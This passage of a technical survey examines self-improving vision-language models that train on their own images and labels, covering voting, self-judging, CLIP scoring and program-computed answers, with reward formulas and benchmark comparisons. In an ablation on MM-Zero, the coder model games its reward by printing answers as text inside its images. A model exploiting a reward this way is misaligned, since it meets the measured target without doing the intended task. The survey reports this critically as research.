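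$$R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \left[\min(s_i,\ 0.5) + \min(c_i,\ 1 - c_i)\right]$$

where e is 1 if the program renders and 0 if it fails, s is the share of the solver's answers to the easy question that match the proposer's, and c is the solver's agreement on the hard question.

Suppose the coder writes four programs and the solver tries each question five times:

| Program | Renders? | Easy answers that match | Agreement on the hard question | Contribution |
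|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| 4 | No | none | none | 0 |

The proposer's reward is 2.0/4 = 0.5. The third picture is probably unreadable, yet it contributes more than the second, because a bad drawing also makes the solver's answers inconsistent. Li and colleagues limit the harm by training the solver only on pictures where more than half of its answers to the easy question match and its score on the hard question is between 0.27 and 0.75. Smaller terms in the reward penalise hard questions that turn out to be easy, near-duplicate proposals, and any type of picture that makes up more than half of a batch.

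The coder receives a reward of 1 for a picture that renders, plus the same scores for the easy and hard questions, with small deductions for errors. The solver receives 0.9 for matching the vote and 0.1 for the right format.

About 70% of the pictures rendered successfully for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and about 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model. This rate rose during training, as did the share of rendered pictures from which the solver could answer the easy question, though Li and colleagues show that share only in a graph. They attribute the smallest model's smaller gain to its low rendering rate, but by their averages it gained 3.2 points, almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter model's 3.4. Failed drawings therefore seem to waste computing time more than they limit what the solver learns.

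Qwen3-VL-8B gained the 3.4 points over three rounds, rising from 50.7 to 54.1. Both scores are averages over all ten benchmarks, although the paper describes the rise as a 4-point gain in visual mathematics. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 47.1 to 51.3. MiMo-VL-7B gained more, rising from 50.9 to 56.0. Two more rounds raised Qwen3-VL-8B only to 54.5.

Li and colleagues also tested removing parts of the reward. Without the cap of 0.5 on the easy question, the coder increasingly printed the answers as text inside the pictures, which left the solver less to work out, and the average after three rounds was 52.3. Without the penalty for overused picture types, the pictures converged on a few that render easily, such as histograms. The average rose from 50.3 to 51.7 in the first round, then fell to 49.4. Having a model make its own images therefore doesn't guarantee variety,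 even though code could draw almost anything.

MM-Zero depends on how well the seed model can write drawing code and on what kinds of picture that code can draw. Its prompt lists charts, diagrams, geometry, timelines, maps, tables and "other". The code also contains exact values, but MM-Zero doesn't use them when it labels hard questions by vote. Computing those labels from the drawing's data would avoid the unreliable votes described above.

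### Images from a unified model

A unified model can generate its own pictures, so it needs neither an image collection nor drawing code. It can write the prompt "three white mugs on a wooden table", generate the picture, and use "three" as the label for a counting question. SUDER and UniRL, which Deng and colleagues place at their highest level, train models of this type. Generated pictures can show things that are hard to draw in code, such as fur, steam or a cluttered shelf.

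The pipeline then depends on how accurately the generator follows its prompts. A program written to draw three circles will draw exactly three, but an image generator may produce four mugs from a prompt for three. The label "three" is then wrong, and training penalises the solver for counting correctly.

The model can check each picture against its prompt and discard those that do not match. But it generates and checks pictures with the same weights and training data, so there is a real risk that it will miss its own errors. For example, a model that handles "behind" poorly may draw an object in the wrong place and then accept the picture. An outside object detector would be less likely to make the same mistake, but using one would make the pipeline hybrid.

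### Images edited by an outside model

Vision-Zero, by Wang and colleagues (2025; a different group from V-Zero's), uses a game to work without a record for each photograph. In the main text, the game's spy sees an edited copy of the civilians' picture, with an object added, removed or changed, but the prompts in the appendix describe a blank picture instead.

In a typical round, four civilians and a spy each give two one-sentence clues about their pictures. The civilians then compare the clues with their own picture and vote on who the spy is. The software can score each vote because it assigned the roles, but it doesn't check the clues against the pictures. A civilian whose clue puts a mug on the wrong side of a plate is penalized only if the clue arouses suspicion.

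The votes also determine the reward for the clues. With v_s for the votes against the spy, v_j for the votes against civilian j, and v̄ for the average number of votes against a civilian, the settings in the paper give

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -0.1\,(v_s - \bar{v}), \qquad r_j = \frac{0.1}{4}(v_s - \bar{v}) - 0.1\,(v_j - \bar{v})$$

If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian, v̄ is 0.25. The spy gets −0.275, the three civilians with no votes against them get +0.094 each, and the civilian with one vote gets −0.006. The rewards sum to zero, so the spy can gain only if the civilians lose as a group.

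The two sides do not have equal chances of winning, because the spy has the wrong picture. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a running average of each role's past rewards before they update the model. Without this correction, the model averaged 37.4 on six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, below the seed model's 41.1. They also alternate between training the model to give clues and training it to vote. They switch to clues when the civilians find the spy at least 90% of the time and rarely abstain, and return to voting when the civilians err too often. When they trained the model only on clues, its progress levelled off early, because poor voters give poor feedback on clues.

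Outside help is limited to preparing the picture pairs. For the photographs, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from ImgEdit, an existing dataset of edited images. ChatGPT and the image editor Nano Banana could not reliably control chart details such as axis ticks and bar widths, so, according to the appendix, GPT-4o read each chart into a data file and swapped two values, and a Python program drew the new chart. In the main text, the editing is attributed to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues report that the photograph and chart sets cost tens of dollars. For the third set, a script rendered 2,000 pairs of scenes without an outside model, in about six hours on one graphics processor. Each scene has four to six simple objects, two of which change colour and shape in the spy's copy.

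Here are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training images | Six reasoning and mathematics tests | Six visual tests | ChartQA | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 41.1 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| Rendered scenes | 44.1 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| Charts with swapped values | 43.9 | 66.9 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Edited photographs | 44.1 | 68.0 | 86.3 | 82.3 |

Edited photographs gave no gain over rendered blocks in the reasoning score, and a gain of only 0.3 points on the visual tests. The charts did make a difference on InfoVQA, a test of reading infographics. The gap between the rendered scenes and the charts on the visual tests is uncertain, because another table in the paper swaps two of the scores used to calculate it.

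The quality of the editing also seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the spies' photographs with blanks and another 10% with unedited copies, the reasoning average fell only from 44.1 to 43.9. An unedited copy has no visual difference to find, so the average should have fallen further if the method depended on precise edits. Much of the benefit probably comes from describing pictures accurately and comparing the descriptions, which would explain why coloured blocks work about as well as street scenes.

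### Matching the source to the task

Drawing images with code suits charts, tables and geometry, where exact values matter more than looking natural. It also lets a developer choose what the model practises, for example by drawing more charts with two axes. The image editors' trouble with axis ticks suggests that a unified model would draw charts poorly unless its image generator is much better at such details.

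Existing images are the safer choice for tasks about real scenes, medical scans or satellite views. They can also show things the seed model could not draw, such as a bird species missing from its training data. Wang and colleagues warn that suitable edited pairs may be unavailable in such specialized fields as medical and satellite imaging, and a plausible-looking edit to a scan could show a condition that does not exist. A unified model is a better source of pictures of everyday objects in unusual arrangements, provided that something other than the model checks them.

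Realistic images may not be worth the effort if the aim is better general reasoning. Training on Vision-Zero's rendered blocks raised the score on MathVision, a competition mathematics test, from 25.4 to 28.1. V-Zero, which used mostly geometric images, gained 3.9 points on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge across many subjects. Variety needs more attention, as MM-Zero's histograms show. A fixed collection keeps the same mix of images from round to round, but a questioner can still ask the same thing about all of them.

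Existing images carry the greatest risk of leakage, the presence of test material in the training data. Web collections such as VisPlay's include exam pages and textbook figures, which may also appear in tests built from the same sources. Discarding the original answers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still trains on the images. Editing the images doesn't remove it either, because an edited chart keeps most of the original. Vision-Zero's charts come from ChartQA's training set, so its 1.1-point gain on ChartQA's test partly reflects practice on charts of the same style. Its 4.2-point gain on InfoVQA is better evidence of general skill.

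Code-drawn and generated images are less likely to duplicate a test picture, though a model that saw the test during its original training could reproduce one. Developers can compare all training images with the test images before the first round and remove close matches. They should also check the questions, since a newly drawn triangle can accompany a problem that is already in the test.

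## Letting the model label its own answers

Once a pipeline has an image and a question, it needs an answer to treat as correct during training. A model without outside help can sample several answers and look for agreement among them, or score them as a judge. It can also choose the answer first and then make an image to fit it, so it never has to solve the question.

### Rewarding agreement

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method for text models, trains on unlabelled questions. Like VisPlay, it gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the majority vote and 0 otherwise. MM-UPT, also from 2025, uses this reward for vision-language models and can add questions that the model writes about existing images.

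Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, argue that an all-or-nothing reward suits images badly, because a model's early answers about an image vary so much that many of them earn nothing. Their method rewards partial agreement. A proposer writes a question about an unlabelled image and a solver answers it five times. Both roles use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose original weights stay frozen while training adjusts a small set of added weights for each role. Each answer earns

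$$r = p^{0.7}\left(1 - 0.1\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{w - 6}{6}\right)\right)$$

where p is the share of the five samples that give the same answer and w is the number of words before the final answer. The length penalty brings the reward down to zero at 66 words, so it discourages long reasoning.

The proposer's reward depends on the entropy H of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread:

$$r_{\text{proposer}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(H - 0.90)^2}{2 \times 0.35^2}\right), \qquad H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

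The table gives both rewards for every way in which five short answers can split.

| Split of the five answers | Reward for the most common answer | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4, 1 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 3, 2 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The proposer gets the highest reward when only two or three of the five answers agree, so training pushes it, like VisPlay's questioner, to write questions on which the vote is unreliable.

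In the mug example, the solver answers "two" three times and "one" twice. A hard vote gives each "two" a reward of 1 and each "one" a reward of 0. EvoLMM gives them 0.70 and 0.53. It then subtracts a running average of past rewards. If that average is 0.60, "two" gets +0.10 and "one" gets −0.07. Training still makes the wrong answer, "two", more likely and the right answer less likely, but much more slowly than with a hard vote.

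GRPO would cancel this benefit. Because it rescales rewards within each group, it turns 0.70 and 0.53 into +0.82 and −1.22, the same advantages a hard vote would give. Whenever a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages.

Kaya and colleagues prove a more general limit for a model that trains on one question in isolation. In an idealised form of the update, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its initial probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the seed model. With β = 1, a hard vote raises "two" from 60% to 80%, and a reward equal to p raises it to 65%. Neither reward can displace the most common answer, and chance variation in the samples rarely does. If the most common answer starts at a probability of at least 0.75 and the model draws 32 samples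 per round, that answer has at least a 98% chance of keeping its lead through ten rounds. Only what the model learns from other questions can therefore overturn a wrong majority.

Results differ on which reward is better. Thawakar and colleagues' seed model averaged 65.3 on eight benchmarks. The graded reward raised the average to 66.6, while a hard vote lowered it to 65.0 and reduced five of the eight scores. The largest gain, from 84.0 to 86.7, was on ChartQA, which also supplied about 1,000 of the 6,000 training images. Kaya and colleagues likewise found a mean relative gain over 17 benchmarks of 2.07% with TTRV, which rewards each answer by its frequency, compared with 0.59% with TTRL. A vote among 32 answers without training gained 0.41%, so TTRL's training added very little.

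In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. Their seed model averaged 22.65 on two mathematics benchmarks. A hard vote raised this to 24.45, while a reward equal to p raised it only to 22.85. On five mathematics benchmarks, they also report averages of 34.6 for the seed model, 35.2 for EvoLMM, and between 35.4 and 36.1 for MM-UPT. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because MM-UPT trained on existing questions and EvoLMM generated its own. The training algorithm and the questions probably matter at least as much as whether the reward is graded.

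EvoLMM also depends on its settings. With three samples per question, the reward was noisy and the proposer wrote vague questions. With twelve, the solver's answers became nearly identical and the proposer began writing questions that were too hard. When Thawakar and colleagues trained all the model's weights, the average stayed at 65.3 and the proposer sometimes repeated itself.

VizWiz, a set of photographs with questions from blind people, provides a clear example of majority voting going wrong. The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the picture lacks the necessary information. BAGEL-7B, the unified model that Kaya and colleagues used, overuses this reply, for example when asked the colour of a clearly visible cat. During TTRL training, "unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of the steps. Most steps gave no training signal because every sample earned the same reward,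 and 79.3% of the rest reinforced "unanswerable". Partial credit for agreement would not have solved this, because the samples hardly disagreed.

### Judging its own answers

A model can judge its own answers and distinguish a careful solution from a lucky guess, which a vote can't do if both end in the same answer. As early as 2023, a text-only experiment had one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) train itself, with a reported win rate of 66%. However, a win rate measures how often answers are preferred, so it can count incorrect answers as wins.

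Kaya and colleagues tested a simple version of self-judging, SRLM, on BAGEL-7B. The model answers each question four times and scores every answer out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO, and ties are dropped. The mean gain was 0.87%, and the run took 251 times as long as answering the questions once, mostly because of the judging.

Wu and colleagues combine judging with voting. They start with questions from existing mathematics and geometry datasets and discard the answers. The model responds to each question eight times, and a frozen copy of the seed model gives each response a score s between 0 and 1. Half of the score is for correctness, 30% is for reasoning and 20% is for use of the image. The reward is R = p · g(s), less 0.5 for a response in the wrong format, where

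$$g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

and σ is the same function as in DPO. Wu and colleagues keep g within narrow bounds so that errors by the judge cannot dominate training.

At the published settings, g ranges only from 0.94 for the worst possible response to 1.03 for the best. With eight samples, the judge can break a tie but can't overturn a four-to-three vote. In the mug example, a perfect judge scores each "two" 0 and each "one" 1, but the incorrect "two" still gets a higher reward, 0.56 compared with 0.41 for "one".

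Wu and colleagues then turn the rewards into a target distribution that weights each response in proportion to exp(R), and they describe training as a gradual move towards it. In the mug example, "two" has a total share of 60% before training. Its share in the target is 63.5% with the perfect judge and 65.7% with a judge that is always wrong.

The method still did much better than voting alone. This table shows the average of two mathematics benchmarks, MathVision and DynaMath, for each version of the reward:

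| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 22.65 |
| Share of matching answers, p | 22.85 |
| Judge's score alone | 24.20 |
| Hard vote | 24.45 |
| Hard vote with judge | 25.55 |
| p with judge | 26.90 |
| p with judge and target distribution | 27.55 |

The judge can almost never change the result of a vote, so most of its contribution must come from elsewhere, likely in part from ranking responses that share a final answer. If all eight responses agree, a vote gives no signal, but the judge can still score those with sounder reasoning higher. Using the judge's score alone made training unstable and responses longer.

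On five mathematics benchmarks, the full method raised the average from 34.6 to between 37.0 and 37.9, depending on the training set. Supervised GRPO, which uses the datasets' correct answers, reached between 37.5 and 37.7. Matching supervised training is impressive, although the headline gain on MathVision, from 25.0 to 30.9, is about 18 more problems solved out of 304. The method took 1.4 times as long as supervised GRPO.

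The judge's choice was right only slightly more often than the most common answer. On a batch of problems from Geometry3K, one of the training sets, the most common answer was right 36.3% of the time and the judge's choice 40.2%. The two matched on 41.2% of the problems. After training, the accuracies were 48.6% and 50.3%, and the two matched on 73.8%. Agreement should rise as the model learns to produce answers the judge picks, but this also gives the judge fewer chances to catch a mistake.

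On one Geometry3K problem, the model and the frozen judge made the same error. The corners of a quadrilateral divide each side of a 9-foot square in the ratio 1:2. The quadrilateral's sides are √(3² + 6²) = √45 feet long, so its area is 45 square feet. The model took the side to be 6 feet and answered 36. Most of its samples gave this answer, the frozen judge scored it highly, and the model still answered 36 after training.

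Training also narrowed the range of answers. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the chance that at least one of ten samples was right was 57% for the seed model, 54% after Wu and colleagues' method and 48% after hard voting. Supervised GRPO reduced it to 53%, so some narrowing occurs even with correct labels.

### Training the judge on its own output

Wu and colleagues note that their judge never improves, which limits how much it can improve the model. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, train the judge itself. This requires pairs of better and worse answers, which people normally label. Lin and colleagues instead have the model create each pair so that one answer is known, or at least likely, to be better.

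For captions and other long answers, the model writes a response and then a second version with deliberate errors. In one example, the original describes modern skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys in a busy downtown area, while the altered version describes colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys in a quiet suburb. The method labels the original as better, so the original needs to be more accurate than the altered version but not fully correct.

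This approach is unsuitable for multiple-choice or numerical questions, because changing "A" to "D" may produce an obviously wrong answer that teaches the judge little. For these questions, Lin and colleagues have the model answer many times, then treat the majority answer as the better one and a randomly chosen different answer as the worse one. They keep only questions where at least five responses are identical.

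The current judge then compares the answers in each pair and explains its choice. It does this in both orders because models tend to favour whichever answer comes first. If it picks the expected answer both times, its explanations and verdicts become training data. The trained judge then repeats the process, producing new verdicts.

Lin and colleagues used Llama-3.2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, and about 100,000 prompts from an existing dataset. They tested the model on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, where a judge must choose the better of two responses.

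| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B before training | 0.383 | 0.499 |
| After round 1 | 0.452 | 0.519 |
| After round 2 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| After round 3 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| After round 4 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.539 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o | 0.624 | 0.713 |

The paper's abstract gives the final VL-RewardBench score as 0.51, lower than the 0.538 in its results. The improvement is large either way, but guessing between two responses would score about 0.5, so the trained judge is only a little better than chance overall. Training mostly raised a model that started well below chance to about chance level. The judge did best on visual question answering in Multimodal RewardBench, rising from 0.565 to 0.689. On safety it rose only from 0.317 to 0.329, perhaps because altered captions and wrong answers contain few examples of unsafe responses.

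The way the pairs are built can also produce wrong labels. If most sampled answers for the photograph of one mug are "two", then "two" becomes the better answer and "one" may become the worse. A judge that also miscounts will choose "two" in both orders, so the mislabeled pair passes the filter. If the judge counts correctly, it will choose "one", and the filter will remove an example that could have corrected the error. Captions carry a smaller risk of wrong labels, which arises when a deliberate change happens to make a false detail true.

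### Choosing the answer before making the image

SIMIT, by Kaya and colleagues, avoids labelling the question the model is stuck on. The model makes practice examples of a similar kind, and fixes the answer to each before the image exists. For a test question about a chart, for example, it can decide that a new chart will have its highest bar in March, then draw that chart. The steps are as follows:

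1. BAGEL-7B answers the test question. The average probability of the words in its answer serves as a measure of confidence.
2. It sets the number of practice examples, up to a limit of four or six. Low confidence leads to more examples, and high confidence can lead to none.
3. For each example it writes a question, a short answer, and a description of an image in which that answer is correct.
4. It sorts the description into one of 17 types. Natural scenes go to BAGEL's own image generator, and charts, circuits, geometry and other structured pictures go to drawing programs. To draw a pentagon inside a circle, BAGEL supplies the centre, the radius and the number of sides, and a program computes the corners.
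5. BAGEL compares the image with the description and scores the match out of 100. If the score is below 50, it revises the drawing instructions and tries again, for up to five rounds. The question, the answer and the original description do not change.
6. It measures how probable it finds the intended answer when it sees the image, and drops examples that are too easy or too hard.
7. The remaining examples go into the prompt or into a training set, and BAGEL answers the test question again.

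The check in step 5 is lenient. Its scoring guide gives an image with a clear factual error, such as a wrong count, a score between 40 and 69, so some of these images pass. The difficulty filter should remove some of those, because a model shown four cups will usually assign a low probability to the intended answer, "three".

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of each part by training BAGEL on the examples for a whole test set. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not used in the pipeline, judged whether the examples were correct.

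| Version | Mean relative gain | Examples judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 6.39% | 86.0% |
| Same number of examples for every question | 3.27% | 83.5% |
| Same number, no difficulty filter | 4.35% | 81.8% |
| Same number, no filter, no instructions to vary the examples | 3.47% | 85.6% |
| Same number, no filter, no drawing programs | 1.69% | 82.9% |
| Same number, no filter, no image check | 3.08% | 75.4% |

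The second row is lower than the third because Kaya and colleagues had tuned the filter and the number of examples together. Removing the instructions to vary the examples made more of them correct but made the set less useful, so accuracy alone isn't enough. Of the last three parts, the drawing programs made the largest difference. Without them, the pictures come from BAGEL's own generator, which often produces unreadable text. The image check presumably discards many of those pictures, which would explain why the remaining examples are still mostly correct but help much less.

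Another comparison tested whether the model needs both a new question and a new image, with the number of examples fixed and no difficulty filter. New questions about the original test images lowered the mean score by 2.14%. New images for the original questions raised it by 1.57%, and making both new raised it by 4.35%. Kaya and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. Another possible reason is that with an existing image, the model has to read the answer from the picture, so it loses the advantage of choosing the answer first.

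The fall came mainly from captions and documents. When the images stayed the same, the score on documents and infographics dropped from 78.4 to 69.6, but the score on general visual questions rose from 64.6 to 66.4. This suggests caution in using new questions about old images where a correct answer depends on reading small text, but it does not show that such questions are generally harmful.

#### Are the labels better?

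Kaya and colleagues compared labels across methods by sampling, for each question, one answer that each method's training would encourage. Claude Sonnet 5 graded these answers with their sources hidden. It marked 12% of SIMIT's labels wrong, against 33% to 38% for four methods based on voting or self-judging. Among questions that BAGEL initially got wrong, the rates were 6% for SIMIT and 55% to 85% for the others.

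The last comparison rests on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 36 questions that the model initially answered wrong, of which 16 had a SIMIT label, and one of those labels was wrong. The other methods must also answer the test question itself, while SIMIT can write an easier one, such as how many legs a cat has when the test question asks for its colour. SIMIT's low error rate is therefore useful only if training on the easier question improves the model's answer to the test question.

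These methods can correct some of the answers a model got wrong before training. Kaya and colleagues divided the test questions by whether a vote among 32 answers was right before training. The best version of SIMIT, which trains on the examples and also puts them in the prompt, corrected 14.4% of the wrong answers and made 2.0% of the right ones wrong. TTRV, the best of the other methods, corrected 9.3% and also made 2.0% of the right ones wrong.

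The benefit depends on how many answers are wrong initially. If 60 out of 100 answers are right, then at SIMIT's rates 5.8 wrong answers would be corrected and 1.2 right ones spoiled, a net gain of 4.6. If 90 are right, 1.4 would be corrected and 1.8 spoiled, a small net loss. The actual rates differ between benchmarks, but the calculation shows why an accurate model has less to gain.

#### How large is the gain?

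The best version's mean gain of 7.20% is relative to each benchmark's starting score, and four of the 17 benchmarks account for about 80% of it. OK-VQA, which asks questions requiring outside knowledge, rose from 37.6 to 54.2, a relative gain of 44%. Two captioning tests and VizWiz gained between 13% and 26%. The other 13 benchmarks gained 1.8% on average. Science diagrams and the group of document and infographic tests each gained 1.6%, and DocVQA, a document-reading test, stayed at 93.2.

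These gains require much more computing time. Putting the examples in the prompt took 25 times as long as answering directly, training on them took 47 to 55 times as long, and TTRL took 75 times as long. On average, a run of the full training version took 253 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 5 minutes for the seed model.

SIMIT also used 50 human-labelled examples per benchmark to choose its settings, and the other training methods received the same number. With the adaptive number of examples and the difficulty filter both turned off, SIMIT needed less tuning and still gained 4.35%, more than any method based on voting or self-judging.

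### When a model's own labels are enough

Voting is a reasonable choice when the most common answer is usually right on the training questions. It takes few resources and can make a model reliably produce the answers it already produces most of the time. But it can easily fail, as Wu and colleagues found when they tested other seed models on MathVision. Training on hard votes lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 12.8 to 9.6, though it raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 38.6 to 40.2. A good starting score did not guarantee improvement, since Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 53.0 to 51.7.

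A self-judge is worth adding if it is more accurate than the vote and makes different mistakes. Wu and colleagues' full method raised the MathVision and DynaMath scores of all six seed models they list, including three for which voting had lowered at least one of the two scores. However, Qwen3-VL-8B's MathVision score rose only from 53.0 to 53.5. A judge that usually agrees with the vote is likely to help less, because the cases where both are wrong will go unnoticed.

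Choosing the answer first suits tasks where making an example is easier than solving one. A model may struggle to read an angle from a crowded diagram but easily specify a triangle with a 40-degree angle for a program to draw. The advantage disappears if the model can't specify or draw the subject.

Human-labelled examples are usually still more useful. Kaya and colleagues compared SIMIT's training data with human-labelled data, using 2,000 examples per benchmark and no difficulty filter. On the six benchmarks where SIMIT's data gave a clear improvement, its gain was 7% to 79% of the gain from human labels. Science diagrams were an exception because SIMIT's examples gave a larger gain than human-labelled ones.

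Self-made examples also work best for the task they imitate. Training on examples made for one benchmark raised scores on related benchmarks by 4.3% on average, but on unrelated ones by only 0.5%. Examples made for VizWiz lowered the score on a Chinese-language test of general visual skills by 10.4%. SIMIT therefore suits a developer who already has unlabelled questions from the intended use better than one who wants a generally stronger model.

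## Labelling with tools and programs

A tool can catch a mistake that a model makes consistently, as long as the tool does not make the same one. Some early pipelines used an image-text scorer, which rates how well a sentence fits a picture. More recent ones use programs to compute the answer, or let the model run code and read text from the image while it checks its work.

### Scoring sentences with CLIP

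CLIP (2021), the best-known image-text scorer, has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. They were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to produce similar vectors when the image and text belong together. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is the score for how well the image and text match.

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, used this score to train LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. They were concerned that such models rely on habits of language and overlook the image. A model may mention a spoon beside a mug because the two often appear together, and it will probably approve of the spoon when it judges its own description. Their method builds descriptions one sentence at a time:

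1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence.
2. Each candidate gets a score that combines the model's own probability with CLIP's rating.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates go forward, and the model continues each of them.
4. When the descriptions are complete, the sentence scores are added up.
5. The descriptions with the highest and lowest totals form a pair for DPO.

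The model therefore writes both the preferred and the rejected description, which Zhou and colleagues argue makes the pair more useful. When GPT-4 inserted errors into a description instead, LLaVA-1.5 could already distinguish that description from its own writing more easily. They used about 13,000 images and prompts and repeated the process for three rounds. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on one graphics processor.

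The score of a sentence s for an image x is

$$R(s) = \lambda \cdot \max(100 \cos(x, s),\ 0) + (1 - \lambda) \cdot P(s)$$

where P(s) is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in the sentence, and λ is 0.9. The two parts have very different scales. CLIP's part can run to 100, but P(s) can't exceed 1 and is usually tiny. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a P(s) of 0.012. If one sentence has a CLIP score of 29 and another 28, the first gains 0.9 points from the difference. The model's own probability can contribute at most 0.1, so it matters only when the CLIP scores are within about 0.11 of each other.

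By this formula, the mixed score should behave almost exactly like CLIP alone. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over its benchmarks, look nothing like that:

| Score used to choose the pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 66.61 |
| The model's own probability only | 68.46 |
| CLIP only | 67.49 |
| Both | 72.39 |

The code probably rescaled at least one of the parts, because Zhou and colleagues report average rewards of about 0.5 for whole descriptions, and a score that can reach 100 would hardly ever average so low. A developer who copies the printed formula may therefore implement a different method from the one that produced these results.

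A related problem is that the same paper's theorem and reward formula define λ differently. According to the theorem, some λ below 1 gives better results than λ = 1, which leaves out the image score. In the reward formula, λ = 1 leaves out the model's own probability instead. The proof uses the theorem's definition, so it supports adding an image score to the model's own score. It also assumes a simple linear model that relies too heavily on the text when the right answer depends mostly on the image.

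Combining the scores helps, but less than the table suggests. The 72.39 matches the average of the paper's results after five rounds, while the average after three is 72.09. More than half of the three-round gain comes from two measures of invented objects in captions. The share of captions that mention an object missing from the picture fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. Zhou and colleagues also tested ordinary self-judging, in which LLaVA-1.5 is prompted to pick the better of two answers without CLIP. This method averages 70.3 on the same scale, about two points lower than with CLIP.

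### What CLIP misses

CLIP reduces a whole sentence to one number, which can hide a single wrong word. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They had GPT-4 write false versions of 1,000 accurate captions by adding an object or changing an attribute or relation, such as describing a standing dog as "sitting". They kept the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a higher probability than the true ones, since these are the errors that an outside model is needed to catch.

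CLIP preferred the true caption in 83% of cases with an added object, but in only 59% for the error type it handled worst. Guessing would score 50%. The samples were small (61 false captions for objects, 76 for attributes and 119 for relations), but the pattern fits how CLIP works. "A mug behind a book" and "a book behind a mug" contain the same words and describe pictures of the same two objects. Counts are difficult for a similar reason, because "two mugs" and "three mugs" both fit a picture of several mugs fairly well.

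CLIP also suits short texts. Zhou and colleagues limited new text to 74 tokens to stay within CLIP's input limit, and Ouali and colleagues removed long captions. CLIP is also not fully independent of the model it checks. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP network to process images, so a detail that this network loses may be missing from both the description and the score.

For these reasons, a CLIP score is now a weak choice for labels that depend on a number, a position or a line of reasoning. Newer methods derive the answer from a fixed procedure. *EVE* (2026), for example, transforms an image with code that also determines the right answer. This works only for questions about the transformation. Computing answers about what a picture shows requires some way to extract facts from its pixels.

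### Computing answers from a record of the image

Heakl and colleagues have the model write down what it sees in a fixed format, then let programs do the rest. Their method, VQS, covers four kinds of image:

| Image | Contents of the record | Example question | Computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Up to 10 objects with attributes and positions, and up to 12 relations | Which kind of furniture is green? | bench |
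| Chart | Up to 6 series of 24 values each | Which has a higher value, 2018 or 2020? | 2018 |
| Diagram | Up to 20 labelled parts, and any arrows between them | Does every labelled item have an arrow attached? | yes |
| Infographic | Up to 20 labelled figures with units | How much higher is China than the U.S.? | 994 |

The last example shows the whole process. The model reads an infographic and records 1,334 for China and 340 for the U.S. A program finds two comparable entries, fills in a question template and subtracts one number from the other. The model then rewrites the question in more natural English but doesn't touch the answer. Three filters decide whether the question is fit for training:

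- **Fact check.** The model checks each fact that the program used, here the two values. If it disagrees with any of them, the question is dropped.
- **Blind gate.** The model answers the question four times without the image. If more than half of the guesses are right, the question doesn't need the image and is dropped. In this case, none of the four guesses was 994.
- **Difficulty band.** The solver must get the question right at least once in eight attempts, but not every time.

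Heakl and colleagues train two copies of the same pretrained model. The first, the parser, writes the records, serves as the checker, rewrites the questions and makes the blind guesses. The second, the solver, is the model they want to improve. People wrote the question templates and the programs that answer them, and neither changes during training. A program can return no answer. For example, the program that compares the sum of the two highest values with the sum of the three lowest returns nothing if there are too few values or the sums are equal.

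Fixed templates worked better than programs written by the model. When the model wrote both the question and its program, only 85.3% of the questions matched their programs, and the solver's average fell from 62.4 to 61.4. Having the model only reword questions is much safer. At every model size, at least 99.1% of 437 reworded questions still matched their programs. The largest model made four errors, all by swapping two years in a yes/no comparison, which reversed the correct answer.

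#### Training the parser without labels

A program computes the correct answer only if the record is correct. Heakl and colleagues therefore train the parser first. It writes four records for each image, and the checker judges every claim in them. A record's score is the fraction of its claims that the checker confirms, so a record with six of eight claims confirmed scores 0.75. The best record becomes a training example if it beats the average of the four by at least 0.10 and contains at least four claims. Of 12,000 images, 4,792 supplied an example.

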